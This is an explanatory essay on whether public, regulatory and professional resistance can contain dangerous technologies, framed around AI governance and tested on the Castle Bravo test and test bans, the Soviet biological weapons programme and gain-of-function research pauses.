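# Societal back-pressure as a safeguard against dangerous technologies, and the surprises that undermine containment plans

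## The argument that society will resist dangerous technology

Societal back-pressure is resistance from the public, regulators or a profession that raises the cost of a technology, delays it or redirects it. It tends to grow as the technology looks more dangerous, much as the back-pressure opposing a fluid in a pipe rises with the flow. In debates about governing artificial intelligence (AI), some writers expect this resistance to slow or steer risky work enough to protect the public. Nuclear weapons, nuclear power, genetic engineering and several other technologies have already met such resistance, so their histories offer a check on that expectation.

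Resistance can come from the public, regulators and the professions that develop the technology. The public can protest, sue, boycott and vote, so a developer loses customers or pays interest on a half-built plant while the courts deliberate. Regulators can require tests and licences before a product goes on sale, which delays revenue by years. Within a profession, researchers can refuse to do certain work, and funders and journals can refuse to support it, leaving anyone who still wants the technology short of skilled people.

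Regulation is the easiest of these to see at work. *We can prevent progress*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, cites the US Food and Drug Administration's slowing of the pharmaceutical industry as a counterexample to the claim that technical progress is unstoppable. Professional resistance is harder to measure, and the boldest claim for it is conditional. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It argues that if AI research carried the stigma of eugenics or white nationalism, researchers sensitive to social pressure would largely abandon it. Perhaps they would, but the researchers who stayed would be those who care least what others think, and a worried public might not choose that group to do the work.

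Containment, by contrast, is the ability to monitor and "control, limit, and, if need be, close down" a technology, whether it is still in development or already released. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses the term this way in *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023). Monitoring is necessary because nobody can limit work that nobody can see. Nuclear reactors are a small example of containment, since their designers make sure that operators can shut them down fast in an emergency. *Can a technology really be stopped?* proposes the same for AI chips and large data centres, and adds that a halt disrupts less when inspectors can verify more, since they can then let harmless work continue.

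A society can have back-pressure without containment. Protesters may scare investors away from a technology, even though no inspector could find it if a determined group built it in secret. The reverse also happens, as when a government tightly controls a weapons programme that the public has never heard of.

Every containment plan depends on containment assumptions, which are beliefs about the technology or its makers that must be true for the plan to work. For example, a plan may assume that only a large factory can produce the technology, or that states will comply with a treaty they sign. A surprise is a development that the planners did not allow for and that makes one of these assumptions false.

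### The premises

Spelled out, the argument that back-pressure will protect us needs five premises.

1. The danger becomes visible. People outside the laboratory or company come to see that the technology could do serious harm, and they see it before the worst has happened.
2. People resist. Enough of those who see the danger act on what they see.
3. The resistance reaches the developers. It touches the money, permits, staff or supplies of the people who would build the technology, wherever they are.
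4. The effect is large enough. The delay or the change of direction is big enough to make a difference to the harm.
5. The effect lasts. It holds until somebody has dealt with the danger, whether by a defence, a safer design or a ban that endures.

If each of the five premises has a 0.8 probability of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The 0.8 is an invented figure, but the example shows that someone can find every step likely and still be wrong to find the conclusion likely. In a weaker form of the argument, resistance only makes disaster less likely or less severe, and a partial delay may be enough for that.

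Optimists expect the public to notice a technology's dangers without much campaigning. A passage posted with *We can prevent progress* describes public awareness of AI risk as growing largely on its own as capabilities improve and the dangers become obvious. Often a danger becomes obvious through a warning event, an accident or scandal that exposes the danger without being the worst case. The record before 1970 or so is discouraging, though. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that asbestos, the pesticide DDT, leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases known as CFCs all had early critics, who had little influence because the benefits seemed too large and the harms too easy to contest.

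Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technological risk, also explains why people are likely to resist a technology once they see its danger. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) writes that a sufficiently strong argument that something threatens human survival will probably change what people do, and so help to avert the threat. If someone had published a convincing proof around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, states would have been much less likely to build them. His real-world example is climate change. Use of renewable energy has lately grown by about 15 per cent a year, compared with a few per cent at most for fossil fuels, and he attributes part of the difference to fear of warming. But this kind of resistance depends on a convincing argument, and Nielsen thinks nobody yet has a strong one, for or against,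 about the risk from AI far beyond human ability. He thinks people therefore pick their side by temperament and by the company they keep.

The belief that people will resist dangerous technology can also weaken that resistance, because those who count on it may not contribute to it. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) sets out a hopeful reading of history, in which norms and institutions have increased the "supply of safety" faster than technology has increased the power of individuals to do harm. Violence between people has fallen over the same four centuries in which that power grew most. But Nielsen complains that some AI enthusiasts treat this outcome as close to inevitable and leave the work of safety to others.

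Whether resistance reaches developers depends a good deal on chokepoints, which are scarce inputs, sites or permissions that a technology needs and that somebody can block. The Dutch company ASML has a de facto monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and from 2018 on the United States used that monopoly by pressing for limits on sales to China. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to copy the machines. The US motive was strategic rivalry more than safety, but a movement that wanted to slow advanced chips would target the same chokepoint. Without a chokepoint, the resisted work will probably move to places, actors or methods that meet less resistance.

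A moratorium, an agreed halt to some activity, is the clearest instrument of resistance in terms of size and duration. It is de facto when it holds in practice without a formal rule. Either kind gives people time, and the argument then depends on how they use it.

### The case that technology spreads anyway

The opposing view is that useful technology spreads whatever people feel about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible. People who quote him tend to omit his conditions, which were a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. No ban can be completely enforced in such a world. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy ozone, where a few violators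 do limited damage, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a weapon that copies itself in the wild.

Bostrom later generalized this idea as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that technology can provide. Others argue that competition drives this process, because a state or firm that forgoes a large strategic advantage loses ground to a rival that takes it, so someone will eventually build the technology.

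Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, draw a similar conclusion from history. They argue that technologies spread in waves and that proliferation is the default, and they title one chapter "Containment is not possible". In their account, inventors lose control of a technology once others can copy and adapt it. Thomas Edison built the phonograph so that people could record their thoughts and to help the blind, and he was horrified when the public preferred to use it for music. Alfred Nobel meant his explosives for mines and railways. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not conclude that people should give up, since they hold that decisions at the source can still shape outcomes and that the need for containment grows with a technology's power. But they think containment is very hard and runs against the usual course of events.

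The fatalist view has influenced the people one might have expected to resist first. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports an impression that people who feared extinction from AI long dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing it down.

Much of this is compatible with a belief in back-pressure, because the two sides are often talking about different lengths of time. The completion conjecture doesn't specify when technologies will arrive. In a 2019 paper on whether a future discovery could make the ruin of civilisation likely, Bostrom himself argued that the timing and order of technologies matter even if every technology that people can develop will one day exist. He advised holding back the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones, a policy he named differential technological development. Nielsen (2023) discusses the paper in *Notes on the Vulnerable World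 Hypothesis*. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives a very old example of a similar approach. The followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught cities under attack how to defend themselves.

Temporary public opposition to a dangerous technology can protect people, but only if it delays the technology more than it delays the defence against it. If the technology would arrive in year 10 and the defence in year 15, people would be exposed for five years. Opposition that delays only the technology by seven years removes that exposure entirely, because the technology then arrives in year 17, after the defence. If the opposition also delays the defence by seven years, people are still exposed for five years. A public frightened of a whole field may not distinguish between the dangerous technology and the defence.

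Nielsen also disputes the claim about commerce. Locks will not stop a determined burglar, he notes, but people are still better off with them. He thinks it plausible that opposition, without any law against them, made certain kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential too expensive to develop, and so stopped or long delayed them. A defender of Bostrom can answer that a technology nobody can afford has no large commercial potential and so was never a counterexample. Nielsen anticipates this answer and replies that if public sentiment can take away a technology's commercial potential, that potential was never a fixed property of the technology.

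His other reply, in *Which Future?*, is that the number of possible designs grows exponentially, so almost all possible technologies will never exist, however long people search. The ideas and institutions that guide the search determine which ones do. This argument challenges the belief that every particular device is inevitable, but it is a weaker objection to the completion conjecture, which is about capabilities. Two different devices may give the same power to kill, so a society that blocks one could still gain that power through the other.

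People have held back from developing technologies more often than the fatalist view suggests. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In England nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Such cases are easy to undercount because cancelled weapons are remembered less than existing ones, and because people tend to assume afterwards that the abandoned technology would never have worked. But fear of the risks and public pressure account for only a few of these decisions. Others came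 from cost, bureaucratic infighting or error.

Resistance can also change a technology without stopping it. The social psychologist Martin Bauer, who edited the volume *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), compared its function to that of pain in the body, which draws attention to a problem and prompts a change of course. On his view, the effect of resistance shows in the difference between the technology that arrived and the one its developers first had in mind. But pain is not always felt at its source, and resistance may likewise focus on something other than the underlying problem.

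### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing is a deeper problem than any of the objections so far. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change or stop it, but they know too little about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know the effects, factories, jobs, habits and laws depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

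The car fits the pattern well. Suleyman and Bhaskar recount that early enthusiasts recommended it on environmental grounds, since engines would rid the streets of horse dung. Those enthusiasts knew nothing of global warming. A century later nearly everybody knows about it, but the whole economy depends on fossil fuels. Public feeling about the climate is arguably stronger than feeling against genetically modified crops ever was, yet governments slowed the crops far more easily, because the crops were new and refusing them did little immediate harm to anybody.

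The back-pressure argument's premises about visibility and size are therefore in tension, because the danger tends to become visible at about the time when the technology becomes hard to resist. Back-pressure needs a window in which people know enough to object and the technology is still weak enough for their objections to matter. A warning event can open that window early if it comes while the technology is small, as can a theoretical argument that persuades people before anything has gone wrong. Nielsen observes that societies respond to new threats at the pace of institutional change. Technology can move much faster, closing the window before they respond.

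### Harms that markets correct

Some dangers need no back-pressure from citizens or officials, because customers stop buying unsafe products. Nielsen calls this market-supplied safety, and his favourite example is aviation. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and three of them soon broke up in the air. The manufacturer strengthened the cabin and rival firms studied the failures, but the Comet's sales never recovered. Over the past fifty years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about fifty. Nielsen asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline which single change he would make if he could make any change he wanted. He chose rear-facing seats, which are very slightly safer but which passengers hate.

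Markets resist dangerous technology well when the harm to the customer is immediate and obvious. They do so badly when the harm is slow, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or when it falls on third parties or everyone, as with dirty rivers and carbon dioxide. Both happened with refrigerators. Early models used toxic ammonia, and manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were much safer to have in a kitchen. Nielsen counts the switch as a market success. But the CFCs damaged the ozone layer, a harm that no owner could have traced to their refrigerator, and governments had to deal with it by treaty.

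The case for back-pressure therefore has to rest on the harms that markets don't correct, which are of two kinds. Some harms are obvious but fall on people who aren't customers. Public resistance can address these, because people who live beside a poisoned river can protest and sue even if they never bought the factory's product. Other harms are slow, diffuse or hard to measure, and the public has as much trouble seeing them as customers do. Resistance then has to wait for scientists to demonstrate the harm, and the evidence may arrive after the technology has become entrenched.

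Public attitudes have changed since the days of leaded petrol. Nielsen notes that new products in many fields now have to get past regulators that barely existed before about 1970, and he suggests that greater caution may partly explain the slower economic growth since then. If he is right, back-pressure today is stronger and quicker than the old cases imply. It also has a higher economic cost, because the same regulators delay products that would have done no harm.

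### How to test the argument on a case

General considerations will not settle how much resistance achieves, and the historical cases can help only if one asks the same things of each.

An abandoned technology is evidence that social resistance works only if somebody was seriously tempted to build it. If armies gave up radiological weapons because the weapons were not much use, their decision doesn't show that resistance works, however many people disapproved. The temptation may be profit, military advantage or an interesting problem, and the stronger it was, the more resistance was needed to overcome it.

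The effect of resistance also depends on who resists and how. A boycott, a licensing rule and a refusal by scientists affect different people, and a developer who is immune to one may be unable to withstand another. Resistance may change the date, cost, design or location of the work. A change of location needs particular care, because a country that has driven a technology out can appear successful in its own statistics while the same work continues abroad.

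The hardest part of judging whether resistance changed a technology's course is identifying what else could explain the change. The counterfactual effect of resistance is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A project's opponents and the accountants who cancelled it will often both claim credit, but a cheaper competitor, a recession or a technical failure may have ended the project anyway. Researchers who try to estimate the effect of protests face the same problem. It helps to compare the case with another country that had the same technology and weaker opposition, or with the same country before the opposition began.

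The last question is which containment assumption failed and what surprise made it false. The strength of the resistance is a separate question, because campaigners can win every concession they ask for and the public can still be exposed to a danger nobody anticipated.

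## The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 and the test ban that followed

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for the United Nations. The test, called Castle Bravo, remains the largest US nuclear explosion. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15 megatons.

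The designers believed that the lithium-6 in the fuel would add to the explosion and the lithium-7 would stay inert. Nielsen recounts that the lithium-7 instead turned into tritium, a potent fusion fuel, and the yield was two and a half times the forecast. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers had therefore discounted more than half of the lithium. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the US government was still keeping the full explanation secret sixty years later.

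### What the safety plan assumed

In *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) reject most of the usual account, which is that fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud, reached people who should have been safe because the bomb was too big. The military task force that ran the test had asked the bomb's designers for an upper limit on the yield as well as a best estimate. The designers thought 15 megatons possible, though unlikely. The task force's policy was to protect people against the largest possible yield and equipment against the most probable one.

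Planners wrongly assumed that a very large explosion would carry most of its debris into the stratosphere, where it would stay until it had thinned out and lost much of its radioactivity. They had some evidence for this, because survey teams could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris from Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952. For Bravo they therefore treated the source of dangerous fallout as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They also added safety margins, allowing for 12 hours of fallout where experience suggested 6, and for finer grains and a wider spread than before.

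The fallout forecast for Castle Bravo included safety margins, but it left out most of the cloud. The explosion sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral. The top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse grains began falling from it almost at once. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, more than 100 miles away.

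A safety margin that is ample for blast can be useless against fallout. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield. Bravo released 2.5 times the predicted energy, so its blast reached only about 36 per cent farther than predicted, and adding 50 per cent to the safe distance would have been enough to escape the extra blast. How far fallout travels depends on the cloud's height and width, the size of the particles and the wind. Bravo's cloud was nearly seven times as wide as the column in the forecast.

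After the test, scientists at a US Navy laboratory used the cube-root rule to scale up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Even though they used Bravo's actual yield, the scaled pattern placed the inhabited atolls well outside the danger area.

Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the atolls would have been contaminated even at Bravo's predicted yield. They point to Union, a 7-megaton test later in the same series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Bravo. This is good evidence that some fallout would have reached the atolls, but weaker evidence of how much. Their own table lists a dose at Rongelap of 3.4 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from Union and 180 from Bravo. However, the two tests differed in more than yield, because the task force fired Union from a barge in deep water, which put less solid debris into the cloud.

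The "Danger Area" around the test site, a rectangle of roughly 335 by 150 miles, was meant to stop foreign ships and aircraft from gathering information about the bombs. Its eastern edge ran just short of Ailinginae Atoll so that the people of Rongelap could keep fishing there. The radiation forecast determined a separate zone, a wedge reaching 500 miles downwind, which aircraft searched for ships before each shot. The rules forbade a shot if this wedge covered an inhabited island, so the islanders' safety depended on an accurate forecast.

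Before Ivy Mike, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For Bravo, it planned to evacuate islands only if radiation readings after the explosion showed a need. The task force thought an early evacuation unnecessary, and the Pacific command thought it politically undesirable. The plan therefore depended on fast and reliable readings. About eight hours after the explosion, a monitor on Rongerik Atoll went off its scale, but nobody there was trained to interpret the reading. A survey aircraft reported clean air in the area, but it had strayed from its route and never passed near the atoll. Orders for two more surveys sat in a ship's radio room for about twelve hours. The evacuation of Rongelap began two days after the explosion, and that of Utirik a day later.

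In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied a far more alarming possibility, that a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. Nielsen is glad that the scientists were right about the nitrogen and wrong about the lithium, rather than the reverse, since either danger could have existed in nature.

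The planners' method may have mattered as much as luck. For Bravo's yield, they also asked for a worst case, and William Ogle, the head of the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away to be safe from an explosion even larger than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths that day. For fallout, the planners instead used the scenario that seemed most likely and added a safety margin.

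### Who was exposed, and what officials said

The National Security Archive counts 236 evacuated Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen exposed to the fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of people overexposed on the islands at about 665. The difference is almost certainly the population of Ailuk, an atoll with 401 listed residents. The task force decided not to evacuate Ailuk, although two available ships could have taken everyone off. Commanders expected a lifetime dose there of somewhat under 20 roentgens and judged it medically harmless, but the normal limit for their own personnel was 3.9. Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and notes that the number of deaths is disputed.

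The people of Rongelap suffered most. In 1954 the task force estimated that those in the village had received about 130 roentgens, some 33 times its own limit. Many developed skin burns and lost hair, and their blood counts fell. Kunkle and Ristvet, who otherwise tend to defend the task force, write that the exposure has clearly damaged the islanders' health, especially the children's.

The fishermen were aboard the *Fukuryu Maru*, or *Fortunate Dragon*, which was outside the Danger Area when ash began to fall on its deck. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors in Japan blamed "serious overtreatment" because he had received at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver ailments that radiation may have aggravated. Even if the transfusions killed him, his doctors gave them because of the fallout,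 and the Americans had refused on security grounds to tell those doctors what the ash contained.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters on 31 March that the wind had shifted. But twelve days later, Joint Task Force Seven reported in *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954) that the wind forecast had been "essentially correct", with an error of about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered (quoted in Kunkle and Ristvet). Strauss also suggested privately that the fishing boat was probably a "Red spy ship". The US embassy asked the Japanese government whether the crew had Communist connections, and it found none.

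Bravo became a warning event partly by accident. The US government had wanted to keep even the word "thermonuclear" out of public discussion. Apart from the crew of the *Fukuryu Maru*, the victims were on islands under American control, so secrecy might have worked if the boat had not been there. But the search aircraft had not spotted it, and it sailed home to Japan, which had a free press, no atomic secrecy laws and memories of Hiroshima.

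### From protest to a moratorium

Governments and islanders objected within weeks. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. On 20 April representatives of the Marshall Islands petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests there or, failing that, to take every precaution and pay for the losses. American officials called the suggestions "eminently reasonable" but continued testing. By August 1958 the United States had conducted 67 tests in the islands, most of them after the petition.

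The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium on 30 April 1954. They argued that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement. They expected a brief political benefit and a lasting military disadvantage.

Scientists gave the protesters facts that officials had held back. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born British physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, studied Japanese measurements of the ash. In 1955 he published an analysis showing that much of Bravo's energy had come from splitting uranium, which made the bomb far dirtier than the public had been led to think. He also joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others in signing a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, released that July. The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference, held in the Canadian village of that name in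 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately about arms control. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

The wider public worried most about strontium-90, which nuclear explosions produce and growing bones absorb. American officials had been studying its spread since 1953. Parents could object to it in their children's milk without understanding bomb design, and distant tests became a domestic health issue even in countries with no connection to the Marshall Islands. From late 1958, researchers in St Louis collected thousands of baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them.

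By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, each under its own declaration and without a treaty. This informal moratorium lasted almost three years. France, which had no part in it, tested its first bomb in 1960. President Eisenhower had already announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, but the Soviet Union resumed first, in September 1961. The next month it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States resumed within weeks of the first Soviet test, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

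The Joint Chiefs could fairly say they had predicted this. Still, three governments that had been testing heavily stopped for nearly three years, a large effect for a halt with no legal force.

### The treaty of 1963

In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The National Security Archive credits Bravo with helping to start the movement for a moratorium that "ultimately led" to the treaty, though this took nine years and a good deal of diplomacy.

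Diplomacy explains the timing of the 1963 test ban much better than protest does, since public alarm had been strong for years without producing a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, and both wanted an agreement that would lower the tension. They also hoped to make it harder for other countries to acquire the bomb. Their weapons laboratories had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they lost relatively little by giving up more of them.

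Protest looks like a better explanation of what the treaty banned. It prohibited the tests that spread fallout and allowed underground tests, which mostly did not, and this is roughly what a public worried about strontium-90 would have asked for. But the difficulty of verification could also explain the choice. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air from far away, while an underground test could pass for an earthquake, and the two sides never agreed on how many inspections a complete ban would need.

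France is a useful comparison because it was not a party to the Cuban missile crisis. It refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty and tested bombs in the atmosphere over the Pacific. Protests spread through the region, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and after 1974 France moved its tests underground. This suggests that opposition to fallout could change how a government tested without a bargain between superpowers, though it took years and did not end the tests. China, which was less exposed to such pressure, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

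Public resistance probably put testing on the diplomatic agenda and made atmospheric tests hard to defend politically, while the Cuban missile crisis and the state of the two weapons programmes determined when the governments reached a deal. Without the alarm over fallout, Kennedy and Khrushchev might well have chosen a different subject for their first agreement.

The treaty was a success for public health. Its three original parties permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere, and levels of radioactive material in air and food fell over the following years. The people of Rongelap gained less from it because the Marshall Islands tests had already ended in 1958.

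The 1963 test ban treaty did little to restrain nuclear weapons. The US Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Opposition had displaced testing to a method that met less resistance. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. Because the treaty had removed the danger from fallout, which people could measure in their children's teeth, mass protest against the bomb faded soon after 1963 and did not return on the same scale until about 1980.

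## Dangerous pathogens: a treaty broken in secret and a research pause that ended

The 1963 nuclear test ban worked without inspectors because instruments thousands of miles away can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Biological weapons give no such signal. A plant that makes them can look like a vaccine plant from outside, and the research fits into an ordinary laboratory. Opponents still won a worldwide ban on these weapons and, decades later, a series of American restrictions on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

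### How the United States gave up biological weapons

In March 1968 the US Army sprayed a nerve agent from an aircraft over Dugway Proving Ground, its test site in Utah. Within days thousands of sheep on nearby ranches were dead or dying. The Army denied responsibility at first, then paid the ranchers without formally accepting blame. Pictures of the carcasses appeared across the country, and members of Congress began asking what else the Army was testing.

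Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had opposed biological weapons since 1963, when he spent a summer advising the government's arms control agency. He thought they were especially bad for the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, because they were so cheap that much poorer states could copy them once the Americans had shown how. In 1967 he and his allies sent President Johnson a petition from about 5,000 scientists asking for a review of the policy, but Johnson did not change it. The administration of his successor, Richard Nixon, did review the policy, and Meselson sent his arguments to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, whom he knew from Harvard. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons. He had the stockpile destroyed and limited further research to defence.

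A chemical weapon had killed the sheep, however, and Nixon kept the chemical stockpile. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, and American forces continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. If public anger had decided the matter, he would probably have given up nerve agents first. Instead he gave up biological weapons, which his advisers considered the least useful because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. He reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway.

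There was therefore little temptation to keep biological weapons, so giving them up is weaker evidence for back-pressure than it first appears. But the programme had survived for a quarter of a century with the same drawbacks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some of it. The scientists and the dead sheep help to explain why a president examined the programme in 1969.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

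The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose as well as substance, so anyone who found a tank of dangerous bacteria would also have to show what its owners meant to do with it. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

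Soviet negotiators had long refused inspections on their territory. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections largely because they thought biological weapons had little military value. The United States had already given up its own, and an unverified Soviet promise seemed better than none.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. By some estimates, the programme employed around 60,000 people in the 1980s, including those in its military laboratories.

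Unlike Meselson, Soviet scientists had lobbied for biological weapons. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that the new genetics could make these weapons far more effective, and military money could help Soviet biology catch up with the West. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation. Because the Soviet state denied having a programme, no citizen could organise a petition against it, and its developers faced none of the resistance that had reached their American counterparts.

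### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners, and killed at least 66 people. The anthrax came from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB removed hospital records.

The US government raised the outbreak with Moscow in March 1980 and said publicly that it suspected a breach of the convention. Meselson advised the Central Intelligence Agency on the case that year and found the meat story plausible. He still thought so in 1988, when Soviet doctors presented their account in detail in the United States. Other Western scientists agreed with him.

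Their mistake was understandable. Anthrax did occur in livestock around Sverdlovsk, and people do catch it from meat. Meselson also had reason to distrust official accusations and ask for more proof. In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison, "yellow rain", for use in South-East Asia, and he and his colleagues gathered strong evidence that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

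Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain and described a programme much larger than Western agencies had suspected. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, but he denied it. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Meselson then led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and in 1994 he and his colleagues published the map that disproved the explanation he had once found plausible.

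The convention relied on the assumption that a state that signed would either comply or be caught. The Soviet Union neither complied nor was caught for about twenty years. Western governments had suspicions within a year of the outbreak, but they could not prove enough to make the Soviet government stop. After Castle Bravo, a contaminated fishing boat had returned to a country with a free press, but the victims in Sverdlovsk had no such route to the outside world. The accident could have served as a warning event, but the argument over whether contaminated meat had caused the outbreak lasted thirteen years.

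Inspections might have shortened the argument, though probably by less than one would hope. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had powers that few states would accept in an ordinary treaty, yet Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from them until 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added site visits to the convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

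The treaty was still worth having because it gave later governments a rule to cite against Moscow and meant that states have to conceal biological weapons. But the countries that complied had no way to tell that the Soviet Union was violating it.

### Pausing research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily, infect new hosts or cause worse disease. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. Unlike the Soviet programme's work, much of this research is published and has US government funding, so opponents can try to restrict it through the federal budget.

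The dispute began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers in the field voluntarily stopped such work in January 2012, much as biologists had done with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. They planned to stop for 60 days but chose to resume only after about a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government issued new rules in February 2013, a month after the halt ended.

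The Obama administration imposed the next pause itself in October 2014, after a run of safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and the NIH had made exceptions for ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when a panel in the health department began to review the riskiest proposals instead.

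The journalist Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that this panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. He relies heavily on critics of the research, but the weakness he describes was part of the panel's design, because it could review only what the funding agencies referred to it, and those agencies had already judged the work worth funding. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the arrangement relied on the parties to declare their own dangerous work.

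The best-known dispute concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH paid for research there on bat coronaviruses during the pause, and the health department's panel never reviewed it afterwards. NIH officials maintained that the work did not meet the official definition. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, the agency's deputy director, told Congress that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not in the sense the rules covered.

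The COVID-19 pandemic, which began in the same city, turned the subject into a mass political issue. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) points out that the viruses in the American-funded experiments were only distantly related to it. Even so, concern about the Wuhan work helped lead the Biden administration to issue new rules in May 2024. The rules widened the range of studies that needed special review, though by less than a 2023 proposal would have. Many scientists had opposed that proposal, so regulators also faced pressure from within the profession.

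The 2024 policy gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

### From the 2025 order to the 2026 ban

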